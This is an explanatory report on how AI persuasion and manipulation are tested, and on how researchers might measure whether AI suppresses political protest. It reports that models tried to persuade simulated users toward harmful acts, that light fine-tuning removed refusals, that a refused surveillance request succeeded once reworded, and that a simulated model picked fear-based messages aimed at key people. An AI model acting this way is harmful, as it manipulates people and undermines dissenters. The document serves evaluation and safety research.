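AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and some now test for manipulation. Persuasion is harder to test than most abilities. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but to find out whether a model changes minds, researchers have to recruit people and question them before and after they interact with it. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in maths or cybersecurity.

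Because experiments on people are expensive and sometimes unethical, researchers also use cheaper substitutes.

| Kind of test | What it measures | Who the model talks to | Usual comparison | What it can't show about dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation experiment | Changes in opinions and small actions | Paid volunteers | An unrelated chat, or written arguments | Whether people would give up a cause they take risks for |
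| Rated messages | How persuasive a text seems | Nobody; people judge the text later | Texts by people | Whether readers would act differently |
| Simulated persuasion | Whether one model can influence another | Another model | Other models | How people would react |
| Willingness test | Whether a model tries to persuade or refuses | A simulated person | Other models | Whether the attempt would work |
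| Request for help with repression | Whether a model does what the user wants | Nobody; a person or program grades the answer | Other models | Whether the help would make a government more effective |

In OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) object in *It's the Thought that Counts* that such simulations assume language models respond to persuasion as people do, an assumption many researchers dispute. Experiments on people avoid this problem, but they often concern private choices. For example, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied 233 people making decisions about things like purchases and personal conflicts, which are very different from deciding whether to strike.

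### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people change their minds or behaviour. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. The 10,101 participants came from websites where people do small tasks for pay.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they might be asked whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements.

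The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups of roughly equal size. The first group read cards that favoured one side. The second talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side but was told not to deceive them or make things up. The third talked to a version of Gemini that also had a hidden goal but was told to use particular manipulative techniques.

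The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation with AI beyond that of a biased leaflet. The British studies by Hackenburg's teams compared AI with a neutral or unrelated chat, so their effects can't be ranked against these.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (about $3 in the United States) to a campaign group invented by the researchers. The petition and the group always matched the participant's final opinion. In the finance experiments, participants could invest a small bonus in the strategy they had chosen, and in the health experiments they could spend their bonus on a trial of the supplement.

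The table shows percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows on switching cover only people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
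| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds and collected more signatures than the cards did. Donations also rose slightly, but that could be due to chance. The effects on opinions were largest in finance, where more people also invested their own bonus.

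On health, Gemini got more people to switch preferences than the cards did only when it was instructed to manipulate them. With or without those instructions, it didn't affect what people did with their money. Without them, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences (50% against 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made Gemini less engaging on health, where participants found it repetitive. The cards also worked unusually well on health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

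The results also varied by country. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to act than those in Britain or the United States, even though their existing views strengthened less often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a model in the places where people will use it and on the subjects they will use it for. All three countries hold competitive elections, so the study provides no direct evidence about people who fear their government.

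### Does more manipulation change more minds?

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model read the policy conversations and look for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, making people doubt their sources of information, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when its instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

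These percentages are rough because the AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only about 57% accurate on a set of harder ones. Experts also didn't agree closely with it. Still, its errors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two versions.

On policy, the version of Gemini that used these techniques over three times as often switched 49% of its opponents, compared with 46% for the other version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the techniques were the main reason people changed their minds, the version that used them more should have persuaded many more people.

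Results also varied by technique. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also didn't correct for testing many combinations, so some of these links may be due to chance.

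In finance and health, telling Gemini to manipulate people did sometimes make a difference, most clearly in getting them to switch supplements. But the researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether Gemini did better in the other subjects because it used more techniques.

Companies that want to test models before release can count manipulative phrases in a model's replies far more easily than they can measure the model's effect on the public. Akbulut and colleagues note that the count could serve as a warning sign if it were strongly associated with the effect. In their study the association was inconsistent, so a low count is weak evidence that a model won't change many minds.

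The list of techniques also leaves out withholding facts, so a chatbot that misled people only by omission could score zero for manipulation.

The study covers only text conversations between one person and one model, and it doesn't test Gemini as a tool for writing propaganda. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own account of the work, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King adds that the company is exploring ethical ways to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs. Such tests would come closer to measuring whether AI could talk a committed dissident out of her views.

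### Testing whether a model will try

Some persuasion is too dangerous to test on people. Researchers can't ethically try to recruit volunteers into a terrorist group to see how many would join. They could use an AI in place of the volunteers, but nobody knows whether it would respond as a person would.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), built by Kowal, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI and several universities, avoids both problems by measuring only whether a model tries to persuade.

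1. The model under test receives a statement and instructions to persuade a user to believe it. There are 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as kidnapping.
2. A second model plays a user who strongly disagrees, with a starting belief of between 0 and 20 out of 100.
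3. The two exchange messages for three rounds.
4. A third model reads each message from the persuader and decides whether it is an attempt to persuade. A separate check picks out refusals.

The simulated user only has to keep the conversation going, so it doesn't matter much if its beliefs are unrealistic. Kowal and colleagues had three researchers label a sample of messages by hand, and the AI judge agreed with them 84% of the time. When the team used five different judges on the same conversations, the measured share of harmful statements that GPT-4o tried to promote ranged from 56% to 65%.

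Every model tested argued for the harmless statements. On the most harmful ones, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in a majority of cases, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 30%. Others, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, refused almost every time. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the harmful acts but tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 of 100 cases, so its safety training seems to have covered helping with crimes much better than inciting them.

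These safeguards were also easy to remove. Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training through OpenAI's own customisation service, and it then almost never refused.

The scores change quickly as companies update their models. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, report that they told Google about their results, and that the rate at which Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme acts was more than 50 percentage points lower in a newer version. FAR.AI's follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that later GPT and Claude models had improved but later Gemini models had got worse.

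APE records whether a model attempts to persuade, but not how strong the attempt is. When Kowal and colleagues asked the judge to grade strength on a fine scale, it did badly, so they kept to yes or no. They argue that even weak attempts matter, because a message that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable, and a model can send it to millions of people.

Simulated users may also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with an AI, Gemini's rate of manipulative replies rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% without such instructions. The researchers attribute the increases to differences between how real and simulated participants talk.

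APE has no category for discouraging dissent. A request to convince someone that "you should stay at home on Saturday" would look like a request to argue for a harmless opinion, which every model tested did. It also isn't obvious that a model should refuse. People are free to argue that a march is a bad idea, and a model that refused to discuss marches couldn't help the organisers. Whether the argument is suppression depends on who is behind it, whether it is honest and whether the other side can reply, and a single prompt doesn't show any of these.

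### Will models help with repression?

Other tests give a model requests that a repressive official might make. The political scientist Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval includes requests related to mass surveillance, repression and targeted abuse. Some are direct, and others are embedded in computer code, which makes them harder to spot.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts Hall's test into 96 requests, twelve in each of eight categories. Two categories, "surveillance state" and "opposition suppression", are close to this report's subject. The others include press censorship, election manipulation and ethnic persecution. The study examines whether models' refusals follow the political pattern that theories of authoritarian censorship predict. It tests models in English, and also tests Chinese-made models in Chinese. A further set of 144 requests, in English, Chinese and French,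 tests whether models still refuse when requests are reworded.

The language and origin of a model matter because models can refuse requests for opposite reasons. One model may refuse to write a plan for tracking activists because its developer wanted to protect them, while another may refuse to discuss activists at all because its developer had to satisfy a censor, as Chinese developers do. A high refusal rate is therefore reassuring only if the model also answers activists' questions.

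It is difficult to decide which requests a benchmark should include. SocialHarmBench has 585 prompts covering 34 countries and seven categories, including surveillance. It leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent, which makes the results easier to interpret because complying with any of the remaining requests is clearly wrong. But this also leaves out much of the work of building a surveillance system, such as writing a program that recognises faces across several cameras, which could serve a shopping centre or a secret police force.

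*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) therefore includes ordinary technical tasks of this kind, based on reports of real surveillance systems. The researchers put the requests to the public version of ChatGPT and read every answer themselves. This should give a more realistic picture of what a surveillance contractor could get done, but it can't show that ChatGPT ought to have refused, because the model has no information about what the customer will do with the code.

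Such tests should also include rewording refused requests and repeated attempts. In the surveillance cases that Anthropic described, Claude refused one request but complied when it was rephrased. A test that made each request only once would have recorded only the refusal.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tests whether models will help with propaganda. It draws on more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian governments, and tests 17 models from eight providers using four ways of framing the request. Most models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others toned it down. The benchmark covers campaigns by one state to influence people in another, so it doesn't directly test whether a model would help a government mislead its own citizens. It also doesn't measure whether anyone believes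 what the models write.

Even a model with a perfect refusal rate would protect dissidents only from governments that depend on it. If one company's model refuses to sort intercepted messages, a ministry can use a less restrictive one or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What developers and regulators look for

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. In the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through conversation, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has just begun.

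Before publicly releasing a model that reached the threshold, Google would have to make a written case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Akbulut and colleagues' method supplies evidence for this decision, but the threshold doesn't specify how large an effect would count as "substantial". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement and doesn't specify when outside experts will be involved.

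Google DeepMind recommends moderate protection against theft for a model with this ability. It reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Society may be able to do so in a country with a free press and an active opposition, but a government that suppresses dissent would also be weakening those defences.

Other companies treat the risk differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous abilities xAI tests for, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks, saying it would deal with it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion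 in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the ability was not yet understood well enough. It relies partly on catching misuse after release, as it did when it banned the accounts behind the surveillance operations.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published separate frameworks to meet their legal obligations in California and the European Union, according to the GovAI commentary. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess their most advanced models for four major risks, including harmful manipulation.

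Article 5 of the EU's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulative uses of AI. The ban covers "subliminal techniques", deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". That condition would make the ban hard to apply to the suppression of dissent. If a chatbot tricked someone into missing a march, a court might not regard that as significant harm, even if thousands of others missed it for the same reason. Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments to detect small harms partly because these may add up to large ones across a society. The Act also exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for national security, and governments often describe their opponents as a security threat.

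Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker, by the start-up Gray Swan, includes a benchmark for "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users. These are much closer to hiding a website's unsubscribe button than to political persuasion.

### Parts of the argument without a test

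The developer thresholds cover only part of the argument that AI could suppress dissent. Google DeepMind's framework addresses weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI that speeds up its own development or escapes control, but not inferring people's political opinions. The repression benchmarks measure whether a model will profile an opponent when asked, but not whether the profile is correct or how many harmless people the model would also flag.

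Testing a model can't show how far people would be deterred, either, because that depends on what they believe about it.

Persuasion tests cover changes in behaviour, but the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, like the petition studies, measured only whether people took an action. It is also unclear how much of the effect would persist outside an experiment. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that it mostly doesn't, because there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale even though campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can use these models. This is a fair reason to doubt the larger claims, but real effects could go unnoticed, because rival campaigns may cancel each other out in an election and there is little evidence to show why a protest didn't happen.

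No current test measures how effects on individuals combine. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one conversations only partly address the manipulation of groups. Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include attempts to change "common knowledge", meaning what people know that others also know. Common knowledge may matter most for protest, but an evaluation that asked people only for their opinions of the government would not detect a change in it.

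## How the effect on dissent could be measured

Suppose the number of protests in a city fell from twenty last year to ten this year, after its government launched an AI assistant and announced that AI would monitor public posts. The government may have dealt with some of the complaints. The assistant may have talked people out of others, honestly or not. People may be as angry as before but afraid to show it, or they may be organising where the police can't see them. Only some of these would be suppression, and a count of protests can't distinguish them from the rest.

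### Telling silence from consent

To detect hidden views, researchers compare what people say when others could trace the answer to them with what they say when nobody can. Asking people directly whether they are hiding their views doesn't work because, as LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) points out, someone who is afraid to reveal an opinion is unlikely to admit to concealing it.

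In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. Each person in the first group reads three harmless statements and says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I would like the president to resign". If people in the first group agree with 1.4 statements on average and those in the second with 1.7, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though the researchers don't learn which people they are.

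Cantoni and colleagues used this method to check how openly their Hong Kong students answered. They asked 790 students directly about several opinions and gave lists to another 786. When asked directly, 21.6% said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, and the estimate from the lists was 17.3 points higher. On independence for Hong Kong, the two methods differed by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance.

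List experiments can also help show why people do not protest. In a 2020 online survey in China, 64% of respondents said they would not protest against the government, and only 8% of that group gave fear as the reason when asked directly. A list experiment suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

The method is imprecise. In Hong Kong, the estimated gaps between direct answers and lists had margins of error of about ten points or more, even with almost 1,600 students. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so detecting a three-point change in hidden opinion would take tens of thousands. Lists can also make any opinion look rarer than it is. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, describes a test that asked Russians about Fidel Castro, whom they had no reason to fear praising or criticising. Measured support for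 him was still nine points lower with the list than with the direct question.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *A cautionary note on using list experiments to measure popularity*, found that list experiments made Vladimir Putin look 10 to 20 points less popular than opinion polls did, but their tests on topics that weren't sensitive suggested that the lists had probably exaggerated the gap. A study of AI could largely avoid this problem by giving the same lists to two groups, only one of which had read about AI surveillance. If the lists distorted both groups' answers equally, the difference between the groups would still show the effect of reading about surveillance.

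Researchers can also ask some people to answer anonymously and others to answer under their own names. Suppose 40% of people criticise the government's AI monitoring anonymously before it is announced and 25% do so by name. If the figures afterwards are 40% and 10%, people have probably kept their opinions and become more afraid to voice them. If the figures are 25% and 10%, some people have changed their minds or no longer believe the survey is anonymous. In Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan, telling people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference, so researchers can't assume a promise of anonymity works.

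Private choices about money can help show whether people mean the support they express in public. A researcher might give each participant a small bonus and let them keep it or secretly donate it to a group that criticises the government. Someone who praises the government under their own name but donates the bonus has probably not changed their mind. The researcher would have to pool the donations and pay them herself so that no bank record linked a participant to the group, and even that would be too dangerous in some countries.

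The table shows what each explanation would predict if the measures worked well.

| Why protest fell | Opinions given by name | Protected opinions | Secret donations to critics | Expected punishment for marching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government fixed the problem | Less critical | Less critical | Fall | Little change |
| AI changed people's minds | Less critical | Less critical | Fall | Little change |
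| People became afraid | Less critical | As critical as before | Continue | Rises |
| Organising moved out of sight | Less critical | As critical as before | Continue or grow | High or rising |

Researchers can't distinguish between the top two rows by surveying opinions. They would have to check whether the problem still exists, and compare people who had access to the assistant with similar people who didn't. To find out whether the assistant persuaded people fairly, they could then tell those people the facts it left out and ask for their opinions again. If people return to their earlier opinions, the assistant had not given them good reasons to change them.

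Hidden organising is the hardest to detect, because people who do it well leave little evidence. It may become visible only when a large protest happens without warning. There is a good reason not to develop a better way of detecting it, because the police could use it too.

### Measuring each step

Even a good measure of changes in fear or opinion doesn't show how AI caused them. To show how, researchers need to measure each step of the argument separately.

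A test of how well AI identifies dissenters should report its precision, the share of the people it flags who are dissenters. The test group should have the same proportion of dissenters as the real population, because false alarms make up a larger share of the people flagged when dissenters are rare. The test should also report how much AI adds to simple predictors. In an invented example, 200 of every 1,000 people who marched last year march again, as do 230 of the 1,000 people an AI system ranks as most likely to march. The system's precision is 23%, but it finds only 30 more marchers than a list of 1,000 people who marched last year. The researchers should record the predictions before the march and check them against who attended, because people who oppose the government don't always march.

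To measure willingness to act, researchers need to observe an action or get as close to one as they safely can. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their names and email addresses, and submitted the form. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2021), Hager, Hensel and colleagues asked supporters of rival German movements to send photographs of themselves at a protest in Berlin. That works in Germany, but in a more repressive state it would create evidence against the participants.

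When researchers have to rely on people's own reports of protesting, the wording of the question can change the measured turnout. For *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert surveyed 1,510 adults in four German cities about a climate protest in September 2019. They offered five possible answers so that people who had only watched would not be counted as participants. About 11% had taken part in their city's rally and another 9% had observed it. Asking only "Were you there?" could have nearly doubled the apparent turnout.

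To measure fear, researchers need to ask people what they expect to happen to them. They could randomly choose some people to read about AI monitoring, then ask everyone how likely the police are to identify a marcher, how likely a marcher is to be punished, and how likely someone who stays at home is to receive the same punishment. They should also ask about crowds of different sizes, because the students in Hong Kong expected a crackdown to be more likely at a larger march.

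Surveys can measure people's beliefs about others simply by asking them to guess. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues asked respondents what percentage of the survey's participants would attend the local rally. The average guess was 25%, more than twice the true figure. Cantoni and colleagues paid students for accurate guesses, but Jarke-Neuert and colleagues decided against this, partly because they thought that paying for particular answers might give people the idea of lying.

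These beliefs can change while opinions stay the same. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) found that news of how many people had attended climate demonstrations made Germans think the movement was more effective, but didn't change their environmental attitudes or voting plans. An assistant that made protests look small could make people think a movement was less effective, and an ordinary opinion poll wouldn't detect the change.

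Finally, researchers need to know how many likely protesters the AI reaches. An assistant with ten million users may have little effect if the few thousand people who might march never ask it about politics. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle to AI persuasion than choosing the right technique, since all eight of their strategies worked about equally well at getting signatures.

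### An illustrative calculation

The measures can be combined into an estimate of turnout. The numbers below are invented and don't describe any real protest.

Suppose 5,000 people would join a march if nobody interfered. An AI assistant reaches 40% of them, or 2,000 people, and cuts their participation by 30%. That keeps 600 people at home, so 4,400 march.

The remaining 4,400 may also react when they hear that fewer people are coming. Let b be the percentage by which turnout changes when expected turnout changes by 1%. Economists call this an elasticity. If b is 0.5, the original fall of 12% leads to a further fall of about 6%. Once people expect that as well, turnout falls by about another 3%, and so on. Measured in logarithms, the total is the original change multiplied by 1 + b + b² + …, which equals 1/(1 − b) as long as b is between −1 and 1. This gives:

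final turnout = 5,000 × (4,400 ÷ 5,000)^(1/(1 − b))

| b | Multiplier, 1/(1 − b) | People who march |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.77 | about 4,530 |
| 0 | 1 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 3,870 |
| 0.8 | 5 | about 2,640 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1,390 |

The AI does the same thing in every row. When b is negative, some people join because others have dropped out, which makes up for part of the loss. When b is 0.5, the march loses almost as many people as it would if the AI were twice as effective and nobody reacted to anyone else. The multiplier grows increasingly fast as b approaches 1. If a careful study estimated b at 0.7, give or take 0.2, turnout could be anywhere from 1,390 to 3,870. The formula no longer applies when b is 1 or above, because each fall in turnout causes another at least as large. The march could then collapse, like Granovetter's crowd near its tipping point.

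Studies of real protests have found both positive and negative values of b. In the German climate protest, each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a person's own chance of going by 0.67 points, close to the 0.55 in Hong Kong. Hager and colleagues found both signs in one country when they gave supporters of two opposing movements either a high or a low official forecast of their own side's turnout. The high forecast made supporters of the right-wing movement less willing to protest, by 0.15 standard deviations, and supporters of the left-wing movement more willing, by 0.17. Hager and colleagues think the two groups responded differently because the left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement, enjoyed its protests more and could expect more public approval.

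*Collective action in networks* (González, 2020) used daily attendance records for more than 500,000 Chilean school students to study who skipped school on national protest days in 2011. Students were more likely to skip school when more of their past and present classmates did, with an elasticity below one. The effect became much stronger once most of those classmates were skipping, so a value of b estimated in the early weeks of a movement may be wrong a month later.

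The figures from Hong Kong and the climate protest can't directly replace b in the formula because they are in percentage points, while b compares percentage changes. The two are equal only when people's expectations are accurate. In Hong Kong, students who received no message expected about 14% of their fellow students to march, but fewer than 3% of them marched themselves.

The calculation also assumes that people find out about the fall in turnout. If the 600 stay at home and everyone still expects a crowd of 5,000, the reaction never starts and 4,400 people march.

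### Ways to run the study

The safest way to test an AI that discourages people is a coordination game played for money. Suppose ten players each choose between a guaranteed £2 and a risky option that pays £5 if at least six people choose it and nothing if fewer do. Before choosing, each player talks to an AI adviser. In some groups the adviser is neutral, and in others it tries to discourage players from choosing the risky option. A third set of groups is told that a monitor may fine anyone who takes the risk. Researchers could also estimate b in the same experiment by varying how many others the players expect to take the risk.

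*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) describes a similar game in which all the players are AI agents. It is a "stag hunt", named for hunters who need one another to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The agents announce their choices to the group, and a program alters what some of them report. The others don't know how many agents are affected or which ones. With human players, this design could test how false reports of other people's plans affect cooperation. Players should sometimes hear from a rival adviser too, since real governments have opponents. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which the regime and the opposition both try to influence citizens deciding whether to act together.

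A game can show how one person's hesitation spreads to others, but the players have no grievance and can lose only a few pounds. Petitions are closer to politics, so researchers could recruit people who intend to sign one on a minor local issue, such as library opening hours. An AI would try to discourage half of them and chat with the rest about something else. Afterwards the researchers would tell everyone what happened and offer them the petition again. This would directly test discouragement, which the existing petition experiments don't, though researchers would still learn little about people who risk arrest.

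Simulated populations seem to avoid these limits, but they may be too easy to influence. A researcher could threaten or persuade a million AI "citizens" and observe the effects without frightening anyone. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares AI shoppers with the outcomes of real sales conversations, and as its title indicates, the AI shoppers don't leave. A simulation in which nobody loses patience with the chatbot would greatly exaggerate its potential effect on a protest movement.

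Researchers can address this by first checking simulated people against real ones. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) runs language models through an experiment originally done with people, in which participants state their beliefs, may revise them and then choose whom to follow. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines how simulated users react when they disagree, although language models both played the users and labelled their reactions. For protest, a good check would be to repeat the Hong Kong experiment with simulated students. If they became more likely to join the march when they heard that others were going, the simulation would have the direction of the effect wrong. The researchers would need unpublished human results, because the Hong Kong paper may be in a language model's training data and the model could reproduce its findings.

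*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses AI agents to explore theories of international relations, without claiming that the agents behave like people or states. A simulated protest could similarly help researchers find out which assumptions matter before they pay for a study of real people.

Only natural experiments can show what happens when a government uses these systems. If a state assistant reached some provinces a year before others for technical reasons, researchers could compare how protest changed in the two groups. But governments seldom introduce one thing at a time. The early provinces might also get more police or stricter censorship that year, which would make the assistant's effect hard to isolate.

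Even a clean comparison may not show why protest changed. Cantoni and colleagues make this point about studies of how social networks and mobile phones affected protest. People can use new technology to learn where to meet, how bad conditions are and how many others are coming, and a study of its total effect can't separate the effects of each kind of information. Researchers also tend to study movements after they have become large, when it is too late to ask what people expected beforehand. A natural experiment on AI would therefore need surveys that began before the system was introduced, in places where protests might never happen.

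González's study shows that official records can help measure protest without relying on people to remember or admit taking part. On 16 June 2011, 21% of students at schools that stayed open were absent, compared with an average of 7% the year before. Some of those students may have stayed at home rather than protested, and few governments that fear protest would give such records to independent researchers.

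### Limits on experiments with real protest

The most direct test would have an AI try to keep real people away from a real march. None of these designs includes that test, and researchers shouldn't run it. The people who talked to the AI could consent, but the test would also reduce support for the other marchers' cause, and those marchers could not consent. Participants who stayed away would still have missed the march, even if researchers told them the truth afterwards.

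Experiments that only provide information raise a milder version of the problem. Cantoni and colleagues told students the truth about other people's plans, and this still seems to have kept a few of them at home. Ethics committees at four universities approved the study, and its 1,234 students were too few to make much difference to a march of tens of thousands. The researchers also waited two weeks before asking who had gone, so that they would know whether there had been arrests. These precautions are sensible for a tolerated protest, but they might not be enough for a small illegal one, where two or three people could decide whether it happens.

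Encouraging people to protest can harm them too. González found that Chilean students who skipped school on the protest day he studied were a third more likely to repeat the year. A researcher who persuades someone to march, even for the sake of balance, shares some responsibility for what happens to them.

The data researchers keep and publish can also be dangerous. A dataset that links names to political opinions and protest attendance is a list of dissenters, even if it was collected with good intentions. Researchers should avoid collecting names where possible and quickly delete any they need to collect.

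Whether to publish methods is harder to judge. Other researchers need enough detail to repeat a study, but tested instructions for discouraging protesters would also be useful to an interior ministry. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* withholds the text of conversations, but its prompts and code are planned for release. In a study of discouragement, the prompts may be the most dangerous part. It seems better to publish the size of the effect and how it was measured, and to let independent reviewers inspect the prompts in private. Withholding prompts makes errors harder to find, so researchers should withhold only material that would really help someone suppress dissent.

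### Results that could mislead

An AI's effect on people's opinions may be a poor guide to its effect on their actions, though researchers may be tempted to measure opinions instead because it is easy. In the first petition experiment, the versions of the AI that people said taught them most also tended to change their opinions most, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between how much people said they learned and the effect on signing was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. Someone who used the opinion results to pick the version most likely to affect behaviour could easily have picked the wrong one.

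Averages can hide large effects in opposite directions. Cantoni and colleagues' message about turnout encouraged some students and discouraged others, so it might have seemed ineffective if they had looked only at the average. They could see both effects because they had asked students to guess the turnout beforehand.

An average can also hide the effect on a few important people. If an AI discourages 50 out of 5,000 people from joining a march, turnout falls by 1%, which few studies could detect. But if those 50 are the people who book the buses and persuade their friends to come, the march may not take place. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) reports a simulation in which a language model chose how to increase cooperation in a network. Without restrictions, it readily chose intense, fear-based messages aimed at the best-connected members. The members were simulated, so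 this doesn't show that the messages would work on people. But it suggests that an AI allowed to choose its targets may focus on some people more than others, so researchers should report effects on organisers and other well-connected people separately.

Refusals can cause a different error, which is to underestimate what a model could do for an operator who had removed its safeguards. Suppose a model refuses to discourage protesters in half of its conversations and lowers participation by 10 points in the rest. A study that averaged all the conversations would report an effect of five points. If the model always refused, the study would report zero. Researchers should report how often a model refuses, then measure its effect in a version that doesn't refuse. That version would need the same protection as the prompts.

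### What would count for and against

The strongest experimental evidence that AI can discourage dissent would come from people who had already decided to act. If an AI made them less likely to act days later, after they had talked to their friends, and did so more effectively than a leaflet with the same message, the result would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of surveys. Showing suppression would take further evidence, because people might have had good reasons to change their minds. Convincing evidence would be that they returned to their original plans after learning what the AI had left out, or that public criticism fell while the views people gave confidentially stayed the same.

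The best evidence of an effect on a whole population would be that protest fell in the places that got a system first, and that people's fear or expectations there changed in ways that would explain the fall. If protest fell but people expected no more punishment than before, expected just as many others to march, and had hardly used the assistant, something else probably caused the fall.

Studies can provide evidence against the capability only if they are large enough to detect an effect that matters. If a study splits 1,000 people into two equal groups and 3% of the comparison group march, that group has about 15 marchers, and researchers could easily miss a fall of a third in the other group. A large study that ruled out all but a tiny effect on people who intended to march, including organisers, would be evidence against AI persuasion as a threat to protest. So would repeated findings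 that friends undo the effect within a day or two, or that other people replace those who drop out.

These results would not count against AI's ability to find organisers. Repeated tests would cast doubt on it if AI's predictions of who would march were no more accurate than last year's attendance list.
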